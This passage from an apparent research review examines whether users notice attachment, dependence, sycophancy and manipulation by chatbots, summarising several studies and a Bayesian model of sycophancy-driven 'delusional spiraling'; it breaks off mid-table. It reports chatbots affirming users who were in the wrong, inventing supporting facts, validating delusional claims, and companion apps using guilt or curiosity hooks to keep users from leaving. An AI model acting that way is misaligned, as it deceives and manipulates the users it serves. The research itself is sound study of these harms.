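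Kirk and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because people in their trial who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics. But their measure of reliance covered wanting to talk to the AI about problems between sessions and acting on its advice. A conversation about someone's marriage is more likely to lead to either than a debate about British policy is, whether or not the person is dependent.

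Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked people whether they felt attached to their chatbot. In this five-week study, run largely by Microsoft researchers, 89 people had emotional and social conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day. A comparison group of 60 used AI as they normally would. By the end, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached. Attachment rose 33 percentage points more in this group than in the comparison group, but that estimate is very uncertain (the margin of error runs from 2 to 64). The two groups did not differ in how much their scores changed on a questionnaire about symptoms of dependence, such as loss of control and unease without AI.

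Of the 45 people whose attachment had increased, 21 disagreed that they had developed an emotional attachment. They said that the chatbot's unnatural style, limited emotional intelligence and lack of shared experiences had prevented one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that people can be attached in ways that aren't emotional. Some of the 21 may also have gone only from strongly to mildly denying any attachment, which would make their answers consistent. Others may have become emotionally attached without recognising it. Their explanations can't settle the matter, because people who had never used a chatbot could have given the same reasons for thinking a bond with one unlikely.

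There was also some evidence that attachment and dependence can develop differently. People who already used AI more than once a week had a smaller increase in attachment than other participants, but a larger increase in unease when they couldn't use it. Chandra and colleagues made many comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, regular users who check only for affection would miss a growing dependence.

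### People who notice

Many users call themselves dependent on chatbots. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them (26%) agreed that they were dependent. One had noticed that they could not start a project without brainstorming with AI, and a programmer had noticed their coding skills weakening as they spent more time reviewing code and less writing it. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so most were describing a practical dependence.

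On average, however, these 74 people disagreed with the statements in existing questionnaires about AI dependence. Their median response to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the strongest disagreement available. This doesn't mean they were wrong about themselves. The questionnaires are self-reports too, and researchers based many of them on clinical ideas of addiction. Someone who can no longer write an essay without ChatGPT may feel no bond with it or craving for it.

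The people who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length was not a significant sign of dependence, so a user who watches only for long sessions could miss a habit of many short ones.

Teenagers on Reddit describe a more emotional kind of dependence, and many of them recognise it. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analyses 318 posts about Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. In 60 of the posts (19%), teenagers considered their own use excessive or unhealthy and were frustrated that they couldn't stop. In another category of 27 posts, they wondered whether their use was normal. Only 10 posts mentioned worried family or friends. This suggests that many of these teenagers noticed the problem without being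 told, although some may not have mentioned being warned.

These posts can't show how often teenagers notice a problem. The researchers selected posts about over-reliance, and teenagers who haven't noticed their own over-reliance are unlikely to write about it, so the sample includes almost none of them.

Teenagers often seem to have noticed the problem late. Some had lost sleep, skipped meals or classes, or stopped answering a friend by the time they posted. In 13 posts, use had begun casually or as a joke and then become serious. But people may have suspected a problem long before they posted about it, so the date of a post gives only the latest date by which its author had noticed.

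Some teenagers recognised the problem but struggled to quit. One felt empty when trying to stop, and another asked for tips because they couldn't stay off the site for more than an hour. In 15 posts, teenagers described quitting and later returning. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that some companion chatbots also pressure users to stay. But people who notice a problem and quit easily have little reason to post for help, so the teenagers' posts probably understate how much noticing a problem helps.

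Some people notice their attachment but keep quiet about it. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a larger analysis of posts about Character.AI, identifies emotional attachment in 4,432 posts, about a fifth of the total. In 552 posts, users felt ashamed, or expected to, if other people discovered their chats. Someone who fears that shame may know they are attached and still deny it in a survey.

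### Discovery through loss

Changes to two popular chatbots prompted many users to describe a bond with them. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and his colleagues studied both events using 54,861 Reddit posts.

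| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about loss that mention mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Sadness and anger about the loss also increased. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was stronger among Replika users, as expected for an app people use for intimate relationships, but ChatGPT users also reacted this way to a change in a general-purpose assistant.

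The timing is good evidence that the updates caused much of this reaction, but it doesn't show that users discovered an attachment. Some may have known they were attached all along but had no reason to write about it until the chatbot changed. Others may just have been complaining that a product had got worse. Researchers could test this by asking users how they would feel about losing a chatbot, then comparing their predictions with how they felt after an unexpected change. De Freitas also notes that Reddit users probably use the chatbot more than average, and that his team analysed people's wording, not their clinical condition.

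Knowing that a chatbot is a machine doesn't prevent grief. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the case of a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year, during a period of isolation and stress. An update then made the companion more distant. The user knew it was not human but still felt rejected, grieved for it and stopped using it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers and similarly found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress.

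A user could get some of the same information by going without the chatbot for a week. The test is imperfect, because a break she can end at any time may be easier to bear than a permanent loss. It would at least show her whether she can stop for a week, which she can't learn by asking herself how much she likes the chatbot.

### Self-reports and chat records

A better test of self-knowledge would compare what users say about their attachment with how they behave. Phang and colleagues came close to this with about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. They surveyed the users and used a language model to label each of their conversations for emotional signs, such as affection toward the chatbot or requests for support. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend showed these signs in a larger share of their conversations, so on average their descriptions of the relationship matched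 the way they talked.

This comparison of group averages is encouraging, but averages can match even if many individuals misjudge themselves. Considering a chatbot a friend is also different from depending on it, so someone could correctly report a friendship with a chatbot but be wrong about whether she could stop using it.

Phang and colleagues surveyed 1,743 very heavy users of the voice mode and 2,333 randomly chosen ones. The heavy users' conversations contained more emotional signs of every kind, and more than twice as many of some kinds, but the two groups' survey answers differed only slightly. Heavy users may not realise how unusual their conversations are. However, only some of the people whose conversations the researchers analysed answered the survey, and its questions did not cover the same behaviours as the labels applied to the conversations. A direct test would be to ask people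 how often they seek comfort from the chatbot and compare their answers with their conversations.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Human annotators looked for behaviour related to emotional over-reliance, such as treating the AI as a genuine companion or letting it interpret one's feelings. They found at least one example in 63.2% of the conversations, but signs of harm, such as distress or reduced self-confidence, in only 10.5%. A user who notices that she treats a chatbot as a companion has therefore noticed a common behaviour that usually occurs without visible harm, though the transcripts would not show harm outside the conversation.

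Some of these users told the chatbot what they had noticed. One was sad to be confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else. Another had not realised how lonely they were until the conversations began. The transcripts don't show how long users took to notice these things or whether anyone changed their habits afterwards, and many were too short to show either. Among the users whose chats had usable dates, half had histories spanning no more than a few hours.

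### Disagreement over "attachment" and "addiction"

The definition of dependence determines whether someone has failed to notice it, and different measures give very different estimates of how common dependence is. The lowest estimate comes from OpenAI, which found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

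| Source | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Milton and colleagues | Young adults who call themselves dependent | 26% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Trial participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less | 23% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Study participants with at least one symptom of AI dependence | 15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% |

These figures describe different groups of people, but much of the variation comes from how dependence was measured. The variation also affects how much a user should trust her own suspicions. The self-check from the start of this report has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. If 23% of users are dependent, about 58% of the people who flag themselves are right, but if only 0.15% are dependent, fewer than 1% are right.

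Researchers also disagree about whether to call heavy chatbot use an addiction. The analysis of the 318 teenagers' posts found examples of all six components on a standard list for behavioural addiction: salience (the activity dominates a person's life), mood modification, tolerance (needing more of it over time), withdrawal, conflict and relapse. But different teenagers wrote about different components, so this doesn't establish that any one of them had the full pattern. Some of the criteria were also loose. The largest group of posts under "withdrawal" came from 22 teenagers who were upset or frustrated about changes to the site, which users who aren't addicted might also feel.

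Milton and colleagues warn that applying the symptoms of substance use disorders to chatbots risks treating ordinary behaviour as an illness. People also use "addicted" loosely. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans called themselves addicted to their phones. In their own study, unlike in a typical addiction, the strongest dose of relationship-seeking produced less attachment than a moderate one. They suggest that for most people the more likely problem is that chatbots take time away from healthier activities.

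The evidence for attachment has a similar weakness. Attachment involves more than distress at separation, but Kirk and colleagues' main measure was a single question about sadness, and Chandra and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that they felt attached. People can be sad when a television series ends without being attached to it in the psychological sense. These studies show that chatbots can produce some of the feelings involved in attachment, but they don't show that users form the kind of bond children have with parents or adults have with partners.

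The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes self-deception in its definition of emotional dependence, along with intense need and craving. If that is right, surveys will tend to miss some of the most dependent users, because they don't recognize their own dependence. But treating denial as a symptom would also be a mistake, because people who aren't dependent will deny it too. To tell the two groups apart, researchers need evidence that doesn't rely on users' opinions of themselves, such as repeated failed attempts to cut down, or records of use at hours when they had meant to be asleep.

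## Noticing flattery and manipulation

Flattery and manipulation appear in the chatbot's text, whereas attachment and dependence show in the user's feelings and habits. Flattery is still hard to recognise in a single conversation, because a chatbot that would have sided with anybody can give the same reply as one whose answer depended on the facts. To tell the difference, the user would have to guess what the chatbot would have written if she had been in the wrong.

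### How readily chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several openly available ones, for what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions or self-image, not just agreeing with a factual claim. A reply can do this while contradicting the user, as when someone writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot answers, "You did what's right for you."

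On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. The researchers used three sets of messages:

- **General advice (3,027 questions).** People endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 points higher, if the researchers' figure is in percentage points, or about 87%.
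- **Conflicts (2,000 posts).** These came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose readers had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- **Harmful actions (6,560 statements).** Examples included lying about when one had sent some documents and copying a supervisor's signature onto other work. The models endorsed 47%.

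These percentages leave out replies that gave no clear verdict. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. Newer models may also flatter less. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in 2026 that sycophancy had declined across model generations but had not disappeared.

A chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that a user is in the right if the chatbot also often sides with people who are in the wrong. Suppose that half the users who ask about a conflict are in the right, and that the chatbot affirms 90% of them and 51% of the others. Its agreement then raises the chance that a user is in the right from 50% to only 64%. A user who takes the reply as a considered verdict will probably be much more confident than that.

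### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. They did not know that the forum's readers had blamed the person they were playing. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

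| Experiment | People | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

The replies also affected the letters people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement, possibly because the agreeing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

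Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeing replies. They rated these replies about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions.

The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read supposedly neutral replies as mild approval. In the live chats, some participants may also have been in the right, in which case a chatbot that told them so would not have misled them. This is less of a concern for the imagined conflicts, where many outside readers had judged the person to be in the wrong.

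The researchers did not report asking participants whether the chatbot had flattered them, so the evidence that people missed the flattery is indirect and comes from how they described the chatbot. They often called the sycophantic version "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it had only repeated their own side of the story. In the experiment with labelled replies, people who considered the adviser more objective were also swayed more. Some may have used "objective" as general praise for a reply they liked, but they probably would not have chosen that word if they had recognised the reply as flattery.

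An effusive tone is not a reliable warning sign, because a neutral reply that takes the user's side could also sway her. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the replies in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral, machinelike one, and found no detectable difference in how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends. But in an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm tone made people more likely to accept factual answers. In a personal conflict, the side a reply takes may matter so much more than its tone that any effect of tone is hard to detect.

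Thinking that a reply came from an AI did not protect people either. In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had written theirs and others that a person had. Those who thought an AI had written the reply rated its quality about 0.6 points lower and scored about 1.1 points lower on a measure of trust in the adviser's integrity. But agreement shifted their judgement of the conflict about as much as it shifted everyone else's.

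### Recognising manipulation when asked

A more direct test is to show people manipulative replies and ask what they notice. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Siren Song of LLMs* with 34 people aged 18 to 29, many of whom were studying computing or a related subject. The researchers used earlier research and 482 reported incidents to identify 11 "dark patterns" in chatbot replies, adapting a term for website and app features that push users into choices they might not otherwise make.

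For each pattern, participants read a short scenario with two replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in random order. An interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. The table shows six of the 11 patterns, including the most and least recognised.

| Pattern | People who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Simulated emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 of 34 (91%) |
| Favouring particular brands | 31 of 34 (91%) |
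| Simulated authority | 29 of 34 (85%) |
| Padding that prolongs the conversation | 19 of 34 (56%) |
| Excessive flattery | 17 of 34 (50%) |
| Hidden sources of training data | 15 of 34 (44%) |

The researchers used only one example of each pattern, and some were much more blatant than others. In the intimacy scenario, a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old. Nearly everyone objected, but that is weak evidence of whether a lonely adult would notice a companion app becoming steadily more affectionate. In the authority scenario, the chatbot claimed to be a licensed counsellor. The flattery scenario, in which the chatbot gave an inflated guess at the user's IQ, is closer to ordinary use, and only half of the participants recognised the flattery.

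Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the manipulative reply in 310 of 374 cases (82.9%), but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%). These two overall figures cannot both describe the same thing. The lower one fits the table better. If no pattern was recognised more than 91% of the time, the overall rate could be at most about 79%, even if all five patterns missing from the table reached 91%.

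Shi and colleagues first report that 17 people recognised flattery and 15 recognised hidden training data, but later in the results these numbers are 25 and 19. When a participant saw nothing wrong, the interviewer explained the pattern before continuing, so the higher numbers may include people who recognised the manipulation only after the explanation. Shi and colleagues do not say whether this is the reason for the difference.

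Even the 68% recognition rate is probably higher than it would be in everyday life. The recruitment advertisement did not mention manipulation, but the consent form warned that some replies might be misleading or emotionally manipulative, and the interviewer raised the subject in all 11 scenarios. Participants could compare each reply with a neutral one, which chatbot users normally can't do. The recognition rates also don't account for how often participants wrongly called the neutral replies manipulative.

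### Why people miss the cues

Many participants missed manipulation because it looked like normal chatbot behaviour. People expect a chatbot to be polite, encouraging and thorough, so they mistook flattery for courtesy and padding for helpfulness. In one scenario, a user announced that she had stopped taking her medication and felt spiritually awakened, and the chatbot congratulated her. One participant found this reply "heart-warming", and recognised the danger and felt deceived only after comparing it with an alternative reply that suggested talking to a doctor.

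Some participants also missed the cues because they were focused on the task. In the padding scenario, the chatbot gave a very long explanation of a simple programming error. Some participants thought everything was fine because it had solved the problem, while others noticed the padding because the length annoyed them. People therefore seem better at spotting manipulation that gets in their way than manipulation that makes the conversation more pleasant. This would help explain why flattery, which rarely gets in the way, is hard to catch.

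Other participants noticed something odd but distrusted their own reaction. One felt that a personal question from the chatbot had "crossed a line" but didn't call it manipulative. Another, who rated her understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would have believed the chatbot's claim that she was in the top 1–2% for intelligence. Across the group, however, people who rated their knowledge of AI highly were not consistently better at recognising manipulation.

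Specific experience seemed more useful than general knowledge. A participant who had often received false references from ChatGPT quickly suspected the ones in the study, and another recognised a product promotion because a chatbot had once given them Amazon links they had not asked for. Both had learned from mistakes or intrusions they could see. Users have fewer chances to learn about flattery this way, because they may never find out that the praise they received was undeserved.

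Participants also sometimes preferred the manipulative reply even when they recognised the manipulation (57 of 310 cases, or 18%). They did so in 8 of 25 cases involving flattery but only 1 of 31 involving brand promotion. One participant described the flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Another doubted the chatbot's flattering IQ estimate but preferred a definite number to a cautious answer.

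### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

Manipulation is easier to see when a user says goodbye to a companion app, because she has just said that she wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps. In the five apps that sell companionship or entertainment, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit company, used such a tactic, so the tactics are avoidable in companion chatbots.

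GPT-4o played the user in these conversations, so the figures describe how the apps behaved with a simulated person after four exchanges. In three collections of real conversations, users said goodbye in only 11.5–23.2% of them, though the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. They randomly assigned each person a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones based on the apps. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and gave ratings, including how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

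| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Readers' intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

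All five tactics kept people in the chat longer, though the average delay was less than two minutes. The hint worked best because it made people curious. It had about the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't require much of a relationship. People who received it stayed longer but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who received a neutral goodbye. This resembles the separation between liking and wanting that Kirk and colleagues studied.

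Many participants knew that they wanted to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. Only 15% objected or expressed discomfort. Objections were most common after the role-played restraint (33%) and rarest after the hint (4%). Many of those who didn't object may still have noticed the tactic and stayed polite, as people do with an acquaintance who won't let them leave.

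When asked, readers could recognise even the subtle tactics. On average, they rated all five replies, including the hint, as more manipulative than the neutral one. The plea and the restraint also made them more likely to quit and to criticise the app to others, but the hint did neither. The hint was the most effective tactic, so people could identify the tactic that worked best but didn't object to it strongly. However, these readers were watching somebody else's conversation, and the researchers had drawn their attention to manipulation. A user who is curious about what the chatbot will say next may not consider why it gave the hint.

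### Writing assistants that favour one view

A chatbot can also influence users without praising them or asking for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and hidden instructions steered its suggestions toward the view that social media is either good or bad for society.

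People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the position its suggestions supported. Accepting suggestions to save effort does not fully explain this, because they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves on average, and the effect remained among people who spent four to six minutes on the post. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant gave suggestions favourable to social media agreed that it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

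Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said so, but more than half still called it balanced. This fits Mercier's argument that people check claims against what they already believe, but it also shows that this check is weak, especially when the assistant shares the user's opinion.

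People were also unlikely to report that the assistant had affected them. About 34% of those who already agreed with it said that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed. Many of those who didn't report an effect may have been right, because the assistant needed to change the answers of only about ten people in every 100 to produce the difference in the survey. But the question also covered the argument people had made, and the effect on their writing was much larger, so it is harder to believe that so few people's arguments were affected.

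A newer study found the same pattern with more contentious subjects. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues had 2,582 people write about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. In a survey afterwards, biased suggestions shifted participants' stated opinions toward the assistant's position.

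Most participants in that study did not notice the influence, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced it. The Transmitter reports that most also described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced". Mor Naaman, a Cornell researcher who worked on both studies, told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that this is "the subtlest of manipulations". "Manipulation" may be the wrong word for everyday products, whose slant can be an accident of training. The distinction makes little difference to the user, who has no hidden motive to detect in either case.

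Influence can also build up through steps that the user does notice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) showed participants groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Participants then saw a slightly biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Interacting with the AI made their judgements more biased. Participants must have known they were changing some answers, but they could easily have missed that the changes tended to go in the same direction.

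### Believing that other people are more easily swayed

Communication researchers use the term "third-person effect" for people's tendency to think that media messages influence others more than themselves. The bias blind spot that Pronin and colleagues described would lead people to think the same about chatbots. A user who thinks this way may support warnings for the public but see no reason to check her own conversations.

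The experiments with writing assistants fit this idea but don't test it. Jakesch and colleagues asked people how the assistant had affected them, not how it would affect others. A few remarks in the interviews by Shi and colleagues come closer. When asked who was responsible for the manipulation in the flattery scenario, six participants blamed the user, and one of them complained that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. Another participant, who had recognised a politically slanted answer, did not assume that only other people are gullible, and admitted that they would have believed the answer and passed it on if it had favoured their own side.

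People who think they are less susceptible than average are sometimes right. If an assistant changes the minds of ten people in 100, the other 90 are right to say that it affected them less than the average person. But the ten may say the same thing with equal confidence. To find out whether people can tell which group they belong to, researchers would have to measure each person's opinion before and after using the assistant, and compare the change with that person's own estimate of it. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately didn't ask for opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it.

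### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Records of real conversations can show whether users object to undue influence outside a laboratory. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values.

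Only about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe cases of the other two types were rarer still. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The most common way Claude could distort beliefs was by validating what the user already thought. For example, it sometimes replied "CONFIRMED" to claims that relatives or government agencies were following the user. Users usually asked for this validation and built on it, and rarely tested whether the claims were true.

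Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the rest. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, the ratings depended on its type:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
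| Potential for any of the three harms | Above average |
| User adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User took on a moral judgement that was not their own | Below average |
| User acted against their own values | Below average |

The people who had acted against their values had often sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had written. Some regretted it at once, and wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The people who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them. A sender can see the reaction when a message goes badly, but a false belief feels like any other to the person who holds it.

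The method partly explains this contrast. The researchers often identified harmful actions and judgements by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret in a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. Users who acted against their values without regret, or regretted it only after closing the chat, would not have appeared in that group. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and a thumbs up may be for one useful paragraph in a long exchange. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative because the method did not make high ratings more likely.

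Cheng and colleagues worry that models trained on such ratings will become more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested a related possibility using a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by how much people are expected to prefer them. They gave 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies to Claude, and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This selection changed the share of disempowering replies little in either direction.

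### Whether liking agreement is just a preference

A high rating for a flattering answer doesn't always mean that the user failed to notice the flattery. People like agreement, from friends as well as from chatbots, and may simply have gotten what they wanted. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, writing that their results could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. The participant who called flattery harmless manipulation, for example, had recognized it, so that preference shouldn't count as a failure to detect it.

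But what people prefer depends on what they think they are getting. Someone who asks whether she treated her sister unfairly may enjoy hearing that she didn't, while also wanting an honest opinion. She may call the reply "fair" and like it partly because she wrongly thinks the chatbot considered both sides. The participant who found the praise for stopping medication heart-warming stopped liking it after seeing the other reply. Their values hadn't changed, but they now understood the praise differently.

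Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that people often prefer manipulative replies because they don't notice the manipulation. Participants who recognised it preferred the neutral reply in about 82% of cases, which is hard to explain if people simply enjoy being manipulated. But people who dislike flattery may also be quicker to spot it. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking people to rate a reply that takes their side in a dispute, then to rate it again after learning that the same chatbot had also sided with the other person. Those who lowered their rating would have missed something that mattered to them, while those who kept it would be expressing a preference.

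Liking explains the results of the farewell experiments even less well. People who stayed after the chatbot hinted at something more to say did not expect to enjoy it more than other participants did, and most of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave. Liking also doesn't explain why some users regretted sending their partners messages that Claude had written, since they had liked the wording enough to send it.

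To find out which of these descriptions fits her, a user can open a new conversation, describe the same quarrel from her sister's point of view, and ask who was in the right. If the chatbot now takes her sister's side, its earlier agreement was very weak evidence about who was right.

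## Why a warned user can still be misled

A user who asks a chatbot to judge the same quarrel from both sides already suspects that it flatters her. This suspicion could plausibly protect her, because she can give the chatbot's agreement less weight. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, using simulated users who never make a mistake in reasoning. (Kartik Chandra, who led this work, is not the Chandra who led the five-week study of attachment.) They wanted to explain "delusional spiraling", where people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs over long chatbot conversations. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases.

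### A conversation as a calculation

In the researchers' example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The truth in the model is that they are safe, and she starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely. The conversation lasts 100 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
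2. The chatbot privately collects two facts, such as the result of a study and a report of a side effect. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if that means inventing it.
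4. The user updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. A catastrophic spiral occurs if the user becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood at any point in the 100 rounds. The chatbot would support "vaccines are safe" just as readily if the user said that instead, since it isn't steering her toward any particular belief.

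Bayes' rule is easiest to follow with odds. Here these are the odds that vaccines are dangerous:

- new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if vaccines are dangerous ÷ chance of this reply if they are safe)

A naive user assumes every reply is impartial. She thinks a fact suggesting danger has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. Each fact suggesting safety divides those odds by 1.5. If she starts at even odds and hears 11 more facts suggesting danger than safety, her odds reach about 86 to 1, or 98.9%. One more fact suggesting danger raises them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which counts as a catastrophic spiral.

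Suppose half the replies are sycophantic and she says vaccines are dangerous. The sycophantic half will all support her, and so will 40% of the impartial half, by chance, so she hears support 70% of the time even though she is wrong. This makes her more confident, so she states the same opinion more often and gets more support for it. If she had said vaccines are safe, she would have heard support 80% of the time. The conversation tends to reinforce whichever opinion she favors early on.

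With these settings, a naive user who keeps stating the false opinion will hear mostly support for it once the sycophancy rate exceeds one in six.

### What a warning changes

Now suppose the user knows that exactly half the replies are sycophantic. She expects to hear support for "vaccines are dangerous" 80% of the time if it is true and 70% of the time if it is false, so each agreement multiplies her odds by only 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14. Disagreement can only come from an impartial reply, so it divides her odds by the full 1.5. One disagreement cancels about three agreements, and she would need 35 agreements in a row to become more than 99% confident in the claim.

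Chandra and colleagues also modelled a chatbot that never lies but chooses which truth to report. When it is sycophantic, it reports a fact that supports the user's view if either of its two facts does. If vaccines are safe, at least one of the two facts suggests danger 64% of the time. The table shows the same arithmetic for this chatbot, again assuming that the warned user knows the rate.

| Chatbot | Replies supporting the false opinion when she states it | Naive user's factor for agreement | Warned user's factor for agreement | Warned user's factor for disagreement |
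|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always impartial | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half sycophantic, invents facts | 70% | 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| Half sycophantic, selects true facts | 52% | 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.71 |

The warned user in the simulations knew how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but not how often it behaves that way, which made her task harder. She began by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and revised her estimate as she went. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 rates and compared them to conversations with an impartial chatbot.

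| Chatbot | Naive user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts | Spirals above the impartial baseline at every rate from 0.1, reaching 50% of conversations at a rate of 1 | Far fewer spirals, but above the baseline at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining from 0.6 |
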